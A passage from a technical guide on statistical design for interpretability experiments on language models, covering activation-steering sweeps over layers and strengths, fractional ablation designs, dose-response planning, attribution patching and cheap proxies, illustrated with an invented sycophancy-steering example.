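With equal numbers of rollouts, the correlation is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4. With six times as many rollouts in the baseline, it is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. Using the same prompts in every cell adds some correlation that extra baseline rollouts can't remove, because an unusual set of prompts affects all of them.

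A vector with no effect would still produce about three false positives among the 60 cells on average. Because the errors are correlated, these tend to cluster, so many sweeps would have none and a few would have a whole group.

To compare two steered cells, the team should subtract one from the other directly, which removes the baseline. Treating their effects as independent gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the difference in the 400 × 1 design. The correct figure is about 3.3, assuming that the vector's effects on individual prompts are unrelated between the two cells. Neighbouring strengths at one layer probably affect many of the same prompts and, with shared noise, produce similar text, so their difference should have an even smaller error. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) uses a similar overlap between decision rules. Rules with neighbouring settings often make the same choice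 in the same situation, so the method scores each shared choice only once.

Readers can't work out these errors from 60 separate confidence intervals. Zhang and colleagues calculate the covariance of their three gains along with the gains. For a sweep of 60 cells, it may be simpler to publish the outcome of every prompt in every cell, so that readers can calculate the error of any comparison.

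## Choosing which layers and strengths to test

The 60 cells in the invented sweep are all the combinations of 12 layers and 5 strengths, which statisticians call a full factorial design. A team that wants to save compute might instead tune one factor at a time. It would need only 16 cells to try all 12 layers at one strength and then the other four strengths at the best layer.

### Every layer with every strength

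The full grid uses its rollouts better than this comparison suggests. Suppose both plans get 24,000 steered rollouts. The 16-cell plan has 1,500 per cell, so the team compares strengths using 1,500 rollouts each. The full grid has only 400 per cell, but every rollout counts toward the averages for both its layer and its strength. Each layer's average therefore uses 5 × 400 = 2,000 rollouts, and each strength's average uses 12 × 400 = 4,800.

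The grid also reveals interactions, where the effect of strength depends on the layer. The table below gives invented values for the true rate of coherent replies that agree with the user at four of the layers. The rate without steering is 0.20.

| Layer | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
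| 16 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Suppose the team tunes one factor at a time, starting at strength 2. The best layer at that strength is 12, with a rate of 0.29, and the best strength at layer 12 is 2. The search stops there because changing only the layer or only the strength doesn't improve the rate. The best cell in the table is layer 20 at strength 4, with a rate of 0.35, and the team would have found it by starting at strength 4.

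Averages from the full grid can mislead in a similar way. Layer 20 has the highest average over strengths, and strength 2 has the highest average over layers, but combining them gives only 0.27. When the best strength depends on the layer, the team has to look at individual cells.

Some of that shift may come from the unit of strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of activations varies a lot with depth, so one fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It therefore sets the strength relative to the activation:

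h ← h + α‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and u is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. At α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation at every layer.

If the invented vector had length 5 everywhere, and the activations at the four layers had lengths 50, 100, 200 and 200, the best strength in each row would add 10% of the activation's length. Tuning one factor at a time would then work if strength were measured relative to that length, because the same relative strength would be best at every layer. In real models, the best relative strength probably differs between layers, so it's still worth testing several relative strengths at several layers.

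With a relative scale, the team still has to choose how strongly to steer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers how a vision-language model assesses hazards, reports average activation lengths of about 244 to 391 in three layers and steering directions with lengths of 33 to 59. On that model, the contrast between the examples used to build the direction corresponds to a relative strength of about 0.14, which seems a sensible place to centre a first grid. Adding a vector as long as the activation would have pushed the model about seven times further. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses ordinary strengths for its sweeps but also reports relative strengths for its chosen settings, so that readers can compare layers and models.

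### Testing many components in few runs

A full grid over components soon becomes too large to run. Each attention head can be intact or ablated, so ten heads give 2^10 (1,024) combinations, and the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B give 2^1,024. A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the combinations.

Keeping or removing each of three heads, A, B and C, gives eight combinations. A half-fraction could use the four runs that remove A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. In this invented example, A has no effect, while B and C perform the same function and either one is enough. Accuracy is therefore 0.80 unless both B and C are removed, when it falls to 0.40.

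| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.40 |

To estimate the effect of removing A, the team averages the two runs without A and subtracts the average of the two runs with it:

(0.80 + 0.40)/2 − (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = −0.20

A looks important although it does nothing. The same calculation gives −0.20 for B and for C, so the three heads look alike. In this half-fraction, the effect of A cannot be told apart from the interaction between B and C, so statisticians call the two aliased. The effect of B is likewise aliased with the interaction between A and C, and the effect of C with the interaction between A and B. The other four combinations give +0.20 for A, and averaging the two halves gives the correct value of zero.

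Researchers accept the ambiguity of a fractional design because it gives more precise estimates. Such a design can test 15 heads in 16 runs, ablating each head in eight of them. If a single run has noise variance s², each estimated effect has variance s²/8 + s²/8 = s²/4. Ablating the heads one at a time and comparing each with the same intact run also takes 16 runs, but each estimate then has variance 2s², eight times as much. However, each head's effect in the fractional design is aliased with seven interactions between pairs of other heads.

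Group screening removes many heads at once, on the assumption that only a few matter. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* to look for the heads that particular skills depend on. They ablated random sets of heads, balanced so that each head was absent about equally often, and measured accuracy with each set removed. They then fitted a lasso to the results, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero and keeps only those the data strongly support. The heads with the most negative coefficients were the candidates.

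Removing the five heads that this method picked from 100 evaluations of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 40.6 percentage points on average. With 300 evaluations, the average drop was 52.4 points, compared with 47.9 for removing the top five heads after ablating all 1,024 one at a time. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by less than three points in each case. The method's advantage over testing every head should increase with model size, because in theory the number of evaluations it needs grows with k log(N/k), where N is the number of heads and k the number that matter. Doubling N therefore increases the number of evaluations only slightly.

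The list of heads was less reliable. The method recovered a third of the five heads that ranked highest when ablated one at a time with 100 evaluations, and about half with 300. Bair and colleagues say this is because two heads account for most of the damage and the rest matter much less. Even so, with 300 evaluations the method recovered only two thirds of the top two on average. The method seems good for finding a set of heads worth studying, but a team shouldn't report the order as a ranking of importance.

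The lasso also assumes that the effects of removing heads are additive. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It also evaluates a model with random subsets of heads removed, but fits decision trees to the results and extracts interactions from the trees. The extracted quantities, called Fourier coefficients, are factorial contrasts. For a single head, the coefficient is half the difference between the average outcome without the head and the average with it.

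Butler and colleagues applied this to groups of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice history questions. When they pruned heads, choices based on interactions kept accuracy higher than the lasso's choices. Interactions also made up a larger share of the total in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

Bair and colleagues consider interactions unnecessary for their purpose. With 300 evaluations, their method reduced maths accuracy as much as *ProxySPEX* did with 500, and it searched the whole model rather than three layers. But they ran *ProxySPEX* on a tenth of its original budget, and finding five heads whose removal does damage is easier than predicting what happens when dozens are removed at once. A team that wants a shortlist of heads can probably start with the lasso, but a team that plans to prune heavily needs to model interactions.

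### When components stand in for each other

Redundancy is a serious problem for sparse designs because it makes interactions large. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a small model scored 0.84 on a test task. Ablating any one of four attention heads left the score between 0.60 and 0.83, but ablating all four reduced it to 0.15. The four individual losses add up to 0.37, about half the joint loss of 0.69.

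*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) studies a well-known case in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help the model answer "Mary" when given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three changes the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects.

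Adding up the effects of separate ablations can also overestimate their joint effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits groups of related heads into two parts and ablates each part alone. In four models, the sum of the two effects is well above the effect of ablating the whole group, presumably because removing either part already breaks most of the behaviour.

Random groups won't necessarily expose a backup. If each run removes 5% of all heads, any given pair is removed together in only one run in 400, so 100 to 300 runs will probably never test it. Removing half of the heads would test the pair in a quarter of the runs, but few models would still work. One solution is to study a few layers at a time, as Butler and colleagues did, because half of the 96 heads in three layers is less than 5% of the model's heads.

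Gong and colleagues test for backup heads more directly. They ablate each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads intact and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. A real backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every single-head measurement on the intact model. Their method needs only about two evaluations per candidate, but the team must already know the main heads, so it would make sense to screen once, remove the heads that the screen finds, and screen again.

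### Strength as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places ablation on a continuous scale. The study varied the activation of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict when four language models judged whether statements were true. At +1 a neuron had its normal activation, at −1 it had the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 was halfway between. Setting a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, puts it at a point on this scale that differs from prompt to prompt. Two studies that ablate the same neuron in different ways may therefore be testing different intervention strengths.

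For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to its contribution at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the line at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range of responses. Beyond −1, where the activation left its natural range, the response levelled off. Three doses were enough inside the natural range, but extra doses were needed to find where the linear fit failed.

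Steering strengths can be planned like doses of a drug. Suppose for the moment that the rate of agreement, p, follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

Here x is the strength, b sets how steep the curve is, and a sets where it lies. The team wants to choose strengths that let it estimate a and b as precisely as possible.

Each rollout at strength x contributes a 2×2 matrix, p(1 − p) × [1, x; x, x²], where the semicolon separates the rows. The sum of these matrices over all rollouts is the information matrix, and its inverse gives the approximate variances and covariance of the estimates of a and b. Statisticians often compare designs by the determinant of the information matrix. The design with the largest determinant is called D-optimal, and it gives the smallest joint confidence region for a and b.

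With half of the rollouts at strength x₁ and half at x₂, the determinant is proportional to

p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × (x₂ − x₁)²

The last factor grows as the strengths move apart, because a wider gap makes the estimate of the slope more precise. The other two shrink as the rates approach 0 or 1, where nearly every rollout gives the same answer. According to *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015), the best compromise is to test the strengths where the rates are 17.6% and 82.4%. Two strengths with rates of 27% and 73% are 88% as efficient, and two with rates of 5% and 95% are 62% as efficient. An efficiency of 50% means the team needs twice as many rollouts for the same precision.

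A design with three or more strengths might be better. The team can check this without trying every design by using Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz's 1960 equivalence theorem. At each possible strength, the team multiplies p(1 − p) by the variance of the fitted a + bx there, scaled to one rollout. The result measures how much an extra rollout at that strength would help. A design is D-optimal exactly when this value never exceeds the number of parameters, here two. The value equals two at the strengths that a D-optimal design uses, and no other design has a lower maximum. For the design at 27% and 73%, the value reaches about 2.7 where the rate is 88%, so the team should move its strengths further apart.

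In the invented example, the unsteered rate of 0.20 is already close to the lower target, so the baseline can serve as the lower dose. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) includes a logistic example in which the best lower dose in a two-dose design stays at zero under six different assumptions about the curve, and only the upper dose changes.

### Planning for a curve nobody knows yet

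The upper dose is harder to choose because it depends on the curve that the team is trying to estimate. Atkinson and Woods calculate that if the real curve is twice as steep as the team assumed, the efficiency is 58%. If it is four times as steep, the rate at both doses is almost 0 or 1, and the efficiency falls to 6%, so the team would need more than 17 times as many rollouts. Guessing too steep a curve does less harm, with an efficiency of 75% if the real curve is half as steep as assumed and 42% if it is a quarter as steep.

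The usual answer is to work in stages. The team first spreads a few rollouts over a wide range of strengths and fits a rough curve. It then runs more rollouts at the strengths that are best for estimating that curve, refits, and repeats this if the estimates are still too uncertain. The pilot can be the first stage if its six cells include both weak and strong settings.

A simpler plan can also cope with a poor guess. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, study curves with four parameters, which allow the response to start above 0 and level off below 1. The best design for a guessed curve uses four doses: none, the maximum, and one on either side of the midpoint. Its efficiency is about 80% when the true curve differs moderately from the guess, but can fall below 30% when both the midpoint and the slope are further off. They recommend eight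 doses spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, plus a control and the maximum dose, with more observations at those two ends. Steering strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are also evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. But putting many rollouts at the maximum makes less sense in steering, because the text there may be gibberish.

That difference matters because steering curves often rise and then collapse. In the row for layer 20, the rate is 0.22 at strength 1 and 0.21 at strength 16, but 0.35 in between. Two strengths can't reveal such a peak, because a curve with two parameters fits any two points exactly. The team needs extra strengths just to test the fit, including at least one beyond the expected peak.

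The best strength also varies by trait and by vector. Bas and Novak found that a few traits, mostly formatting ones, kept benefiting from stronger steering after most others had begun to decline. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at lower strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept improving as strength increased. A range that suits one vector may therefore exclude the best strength for another, even for the same behaviour.

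*Nature-inspired metaheuristics for optimizing dose-finding and computationally challenging clinical trial designs* describes a model for responses of this shape in drug trials where each patient has one of three outcomes: no effect, benefit without toxicity, or toxicity. The chance of benefit without toxicity is the chance of avoiding toxicity times the chance of benefit among those who avoid it. In a steering sweep, incoherent text can take the place of toxicity. If 10% of replies at strength 8 were incoherent and 37% of the rest agreed with the user, the joint rate of coherence and agreement would be 0.33. If 60% were incoherent at strength 16 and 52% of the rest agreed, it would be 0.21. The joint rate would fall because the loss of coherent replies would outweigh the rise in agreement among those that remained. As before, the agreement rate among coherent replies depends on which prompts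 still produce them, so the team should treat this as a description of the curve, not as proof of what the vector does.

### How far the range should extend

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of why these curves have their shapes. They analyse a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has worked perfectly. In this model, steering by a difference of averages multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here α is the steering strength, and M measures how much more likely the token is in examples that show the concept than in those that don't.

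An invented example with three tokens shows what follows from this. "Absolutely" and "Yes" belong to the concept of agreement, and "No" doesn't.

| Token | M | Probability at α = 0 | At α = 2 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| No | 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The probability of "Yes" rises and then falls as strength increases, because "Absolutely" has a larger M and eventually takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, here from 0.20 to 0.71 to 0.98.

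They also derive how steering affects the model's general ability to predict text. Near zero, the loss grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength makes the damage about four times as large. Very weak steering therefore does almost no damage. At very large strengths, the damage levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Real models rescale their activations before producing an output, and a large enough vector outweighs everything else in them.

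In tests on models from a few million to several billion parameters, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the bumps, the square law near zero and the levelling off. The S-shape for concepts was less consistent. In some layers, punctuation became the most likely token over a range of strengths and the text degenerated. This may also explain why Bas and Novak saw traits decline where the theory predicts that the concept keeps rising, since a judge that scores whole responses is unlikely to find much of a trait in text that is mostly punctuation.

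The theory leads to a two-step rule for choosing strengths. A team first finds the largest strength before clear degeneration, which shows up as probability concentrating on a few tokens or as output that hardly depends on the prompt. It then searches only between zero and that limit for the strength that most expresses the concept while keeping the loss of quality below a chosen threshold. The first step requires neither a judge nor full responses. For example, the team could double the strength until its 40 prompts produce nearly the same next-token probabilities, using one forward pass per prompt at each strength.

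The team has to set the limit separately for each layer. In the invented table, four cells have rates of 0.08 or less, and three of them are at the two shallowest layers. If the forward passes ruled out those four, the team could move 1,600 rollouts to strengths nearer the peaks. But it should keep one strength just past each peak, because next-token probabilities may look normal even when a long response goes wrong later. Other measurements that take little compute can rank the layers, which might let the team drop whole rows from the grid.

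### Borrowing strength from neighbouring layers

After running the grid, the team can make each estimate more precise by averaging it with neighbouring cells. Neighbouring layers usually have similar effects, since a vector added at layer 20 is largely unchanged at layer 21. One simple method replaces the effect at each layer with a weighted average, with a weight of one half on the layer itself and one quarter on the nearest tested layer on each side.

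In the design with 400 prompts, one steered rollout per prompt in each cell and six in the baseline, each effect has a standard error of 2.4 points. Averaging leaves the noise from the shared baseline unchanged. If the rest of the noise is independent between cells, averaging multiplies its variance by ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Without averaging, that precision would take more than twice as many prompts. The gain will be smaller if errors in neighbouring cells are positively correlated, as they may be when the cells share random numbers.

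Averaging also introduces a bias, and its size depends on the shape of the true profile. Suppose the true effects at three neighbouring tested layers are 11, 15 and 13 points. The smoothed value for the middle layer is 13.5, which is 1.5 too low. Combining that bias with the standard error of 1.6 gives a typical error of 2.2 points, slightly better than the 2.4 without smoothing. If the effects are instead 0, 15 and 0, the smoothed value is 7.5. The team would report half of the true effect, and the small standard error would make that estimate look reliable. The team would also report effects of nearly 4 points at two layers where the vector does nothing.

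Both broad and peaked profiles occur, even within one model. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, steered three reasoning models just after they had proposed an answer, and measured the probability that the next token would be a word such as "Wait". A direction built from the models' stated confidence had an effect that peaked in the middle layers. A direction built from whether the model went on to commit to its answer had an effect that rose in the middle layers and then stayed roughly constant through the last layer. Smoothing would flatten the peak but barely distort the plateau. The best layers for the confidence direction also lay in a narrow band. A grid with wide gaps between layers could miss such a band, and smoothing would not recover it.

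To check for a sharp peak, the team can subtract the average of a layer's two tested neighbours from the layer's own score, which cancels the baseline. In the design above, that difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points. A gap of 15 points is far too large to be noise, so the team should leave that cell unsmoothed. A gap of 6 points is harder to interpret, because among 60 cells a few will stand out that much by chance. Testing the untested layers on either side would help more than any formula, since a real peak at layer 20 should usually produce some effect at layers 19 and 21. Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of smoothing during the search to decide which cell to run next.

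## Using cheap measurements to narrow the sweep

Ruling out strengths that break the text removes only a few cells, and full rollouts in the rest still take a lot of compute. A proxy, which is a measurement that takes little compute and helps predict an intervention's effect, may save some of that compute. Researchers have built proxies from gradients, the activations used to compute the steering vector, and the first few tokens of a steered response.

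### Estimating patching effects from gradients

In activation patching, every component needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and token position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects together with a linear approximation:

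estimated effect = (a′ − a) · gradient of M at a

Here a is the component's activation in the run the researcher wants to change, a′ is its activation in the other run, and M is the outcome, such as the gap between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". The gradient lists how fast M changes with each number in a. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

One backward pass computes the gradients for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each activation. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

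The approximation fails where the model's response is far from linear. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.998 on one token, and patching would reduce it to 0.50. The weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 1, so the gradient there is tiny and the approximation predicts a drop of only 0.012, about a fortieth of the real one.

Kramár and colleagues also found that important components can look irrelevant when two of their effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the outcome by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the estimate of the effect through later layers is 10% too large, the estimated total is only 0.01. Their improved method recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass, blocking a different layer's contribution each time. The blocking helps less when researchers average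 over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and exact effects in a small model and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). Even so, on two of three tasks the estimates recovered known circuits better than a slower method based on exact patching. They also point out that the formula gives zero for every component if M measures how far the output has moved from the original, because that distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

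The formula also applies to steering. Adding αv to the residual stream should change M by about α times the dot product of v and the gradient, so one forward and one backward pass per prompt give an estimate for every layer. But this estimate is proportional to strength, so it can't show at which strength the effect peaks. It also requires an outcome with a gradient, such as the log-probability of "Yes", so it doesn't work for a judge's verdict on a sampled response. Nanda found that the approximation works decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream. At most, a steering team could use it to compare layers at low strengths.

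### More accurate gradient estimates

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two later methods that try to correct for curvature. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two activations. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next, and still needs only one backward pass.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Curvature at the component itself was nearly uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, and correcting for it alone made the estimates far worse. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network:

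corrected effect = (a′ − a) · gradient + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. One extra backward pass gives the required product without building H. If the change in activation is large, the method can split it into several steps and correct each one.

Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error of simple attribution patching on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, five correction steps reduced the error from 20% to 4% on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. In one small model, a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, although five steps brought it down to 18%.

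The size of the second term relative to the first can also flag components that may have large errors. In one model, the recommended threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only about a third of the flagged components had such errors, so the flag is more useful for deciding what to check than what to discard.

Researchers still use the simple version of attribution patching. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find the neurons that support each task, citing results close to the state of the art on a standard benchmark. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses it only to shrink the model to a promising subnetwork, then applies a slower pruning method. The combination was 46% faster than the baseline methods and kept cooperating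 heads that attribution patching alone tends to drop from small circuits.

It is still hard to know in advance when the approximation is good enough. A recent survey lists this as an open problem, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Méloux and colleagues found that the estimates also vary more between inputs than exact effects do. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the estimates' rank correlation with exact patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means an identical order. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it.

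### How well a layer separates the training examples

Hundia and colleagues choose layers with the activations that they already collected to build the steering vector. They project each one onto the steering direction, which gives a single number per example, and calculate the discriminability index, a measure that Braun introduced to predict which datasets produce effective vectors:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

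The plus and minus signs stand for the examples with and without the behaviour. If the group means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If each standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Calculating d′ at every layer takes no extra forward passes.

In their multiple-choice experiments, Hundia and colleagues steered only at the three layers with the highest d′, using the usual five strengths. That took 15 steered runs instead of 110 for each behaviour and model. They chose the best of the 15 on 50 validation questions and measured its accuracy on 50 test questions. They then calculated how much of the best available gain it recovered:

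share recovered = (selected accuracy − unsteered accuracy) / (best accuracy − unsteered accuracy)

"Best" here means the setting a full sweep would have chosen on the same validation questions. The median share was 97% with three layers and 83% with only the top layer.

The median gaps in accuracy were 2 and 4 points, or one and two answers out of 50. If two settings disagree on five of the 50 questions, their difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. For any single behaviour and model, the experiment therefore can't show whether the best of the top three layers is really worse than the best layer overall, or whether three layers are really better than one. The medians over behaviours and models are more convincing, but they hide some clear failures, such as hallucination on Gemma-2-9B, where the top three layers reached an accuracy of 0.76 and the full sweep reached 0.96.

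For open-ended responses, the results also depended on which activations went into the vector:

| Activations used to build the vector | Median gain recovered with the top layer | Median gain recovered with the top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These figures are even less precise because they come from 32 test prompts per behaviour. The failures can be large here too. With vectors built from the last response token, the top three layers gave a sycophancy score of 0.52 on Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.84 for the best layer.

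If the invented team kept only the three of its 12 layers with the highest d′, it would have 15 cells left and could run 6,000 steered rollouts instead of 24,000. It would still need to test all five strengths, because d′ doesn't indicate which strength works best. It should also test whether three evenly spaced middle layers do just as well, because almost any rule for choosing layers will look good when many layers work about equally well.

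A high d′ shows that a layer distinguishes the two kinds of example, but later layers may not use the distinction. The projection also can't replace the judge. Hundia and colleagues tested whether they could predict if steering had worked from which side of the midpoint a steered answer fell on. For multiple-choice answers, the prediction was almost always right for three behaviours but close to chance for sycophancy and survival instinct. It was inconsistent for open-ended responses.

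### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* introduces SteerBoost, which predicts the outcome of steering from the start of a response. It generates six tokens with steering, then runs the model once on the same text without steering. It compares the two sets of activations at several layers and tokens, mainly by how far steering has moved them along the steering vector. A set of decision trees uses these comparisons to predict whether the full response will fail to express the concept, express it coherently or become incoherent.

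The training data came from 1.4 million labelled responses covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. On new concepts, the predictor scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of the incoherent responses but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as too weakly steered. It is therefore more reliable for ruling out excessive strengths than for finding the best one.

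SteerBoost searches for a strength that works for one prompt and one concept. It ranks the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success, then generates and judges full responses in that order until one succeeds. With up to 20 attempts, it succeeded about 98% as often as a search that tried every strength, using about 11% of the tokens. It used roughly half as many tokens as a search that starts at the weakest strength and stops at the first success, which is a fairer comparison.

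These savings don't count the compute used to produce the training data, which took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and steering method. The layer was also fixed throughout. Because the search picks a different strength for each prompt, its success rate doesn't measure the effect of any one cell, so a team that wants to measure the effect in each of its 60 cells can't use the search without changing it.

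The predictor might still help, because generating six tokens for each of the 24,000 planned rollouts would take 144,000 generation steps instead of 12 million. A team studying one behaviour may not need such an elaborate predictor. A simple linear classifier on a single activation was competitive on familiar concepts, although it lost 9 to 13 points on new ones. The team could train one on the 960 steered rollouts from its pilot and test it on prompts left out of training.

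### Dropping cells and auditing the rejects

The most obvious use of a proxy is screening, or running full rollouts only in the cells that score well on the proxy. The rollouts will expose a weak cell that scored well, but nothing later in the sweep will show that the best cell was screened out. For this reason, both Nanda and Kramár et al. consider missed components the more serious error.

The team can audit the screening by running a random sample of the rejected cells. Suppose it kept 15 cells, rejected 45, and now tests 9 of the rejects. If it runs one steered rollout on each of 100 prompts per cell and compares these with the six baseline rollouts it already has for each prompt, each estimated effect has a standard error of 4.9 points. A true effect of 15 points would then be significant about 86% of the time. The audit takes 900 rollouts, while running all 45 rejected cells in full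 would take 18,000.

How much a clean audit proves depends on how many good cells the proxy rejected. If there are k of them among the 45, the chance that a random sample of m cells contains none is

C(45 − k, m) / C(45, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cells from a. Assume for simplicity that the team recognises every good cell it tests:

| Good cells among the 45 rejects | Chance that 9 random cells include none |
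|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 9 | 11% |
| 12 | 4% |

The audit is therefore good at detecting a proxy that doesn't work but poor at finding a single missed cell. If the team only cares about the best cell, it should spend the 900 rollouts differently, for example by running a middle strength at each of the nine rejected layers, since a good layer usually works at more than one strength. This sample is more likely to reveal a layer that the proxy wrongly rejected, but the table doesn't apply to it because it isn't random. If the audit finds a strong effect, the team should distrust the proxy and restore more cells than the one where the effect appeared.

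When there are many small components, testing each one that the screening rejected is impractical. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets of them together and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect that the screening could have missed. In their examples, the limit covered everything outside the top 1,024 components and tightened as they tested more subsets. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could fail when backup components take over for patched ones.

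### Adjusting the outcome instead of dropping cells

A team can also use a proxy to improve an estimate rather than to choose which cells to run. The team measures the proxy everywhere and the real outcome on a random sample, then uses the proxy to correct for anything unusual about the sample.

Suppose a cell has 400 rollouts, one for each of 400 prompts, and only a careful human reader can score them properly. A keyword rule scores all 400 and counts 40% as agreement with the user. The reader scores a random 100 and finds agreement in 37%. In those same 100, the rule counts 44%, so the sample contains more apparent agreement than the full set, and 37% is probably too high. The correction is

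adjusted rate = reader's rate in the sample + b × (rule's rate overall − rule's rate in the sample)

With b = 0.8, this gives 0.37 + 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.44), or about 0.34.

The average value of the bracket over all possible random samples is zero. The adjustment therefore introduces no bias, however inaccurate the rule is, as long as the team fixes b in advance, for instance from its pilot. (Choosing b from the same data introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.)

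The value of b affects only the precision. Let y be the outcome, x the proxy, σ_y and σ_x their standard deviations, and ρ their correlation. If the team knows the average of x exactly, the adjusted estimate has the variance of y − bx divided by the sample size n, and

variance of (y − bx) = σ_y² − 2bρσ_xσ_y + b²σ_x²

This variance is smallest when b = ρσ_y/σ_x, where it equals σ_y²(1 − ρ²). A correlation of ρ = 0.5 therefore removes only 25% of the variance, while ρ = 0.9 removes 81%. Statisticians call x a control variate.

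Usually the team has to estimate the average of x too, from a larger set of N rollouts. This is two-phase sampling. We can split y into a part that x predicts, with variance ρ²σ_y², and a remainder with variance (1 − ρ²)σ_y². The team averages the predicted part over all N rollouts but the remainder only over the n with a measured outcome:

squared standard error = σ_y² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

In the example, with a true rate of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. It would be 4.8 points using the 100 human scores alone and 2.4 points if the human reader scored all 400.

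### When the adjustment pays

Suppose measuring x costs c and measuring y costs C. With the best split of a fixed budget between the two, the squared standard error is (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c/C))² times what it would be if the team spent everything on y. The proxy pays when this factor is below 1, which means

C/c > ((1 + √(1 − ρ²))/ρ)²

| Correlation | Variance left if the proxy's average is known | How many times the proxy's cost the outcome must exceed |
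|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.5 |

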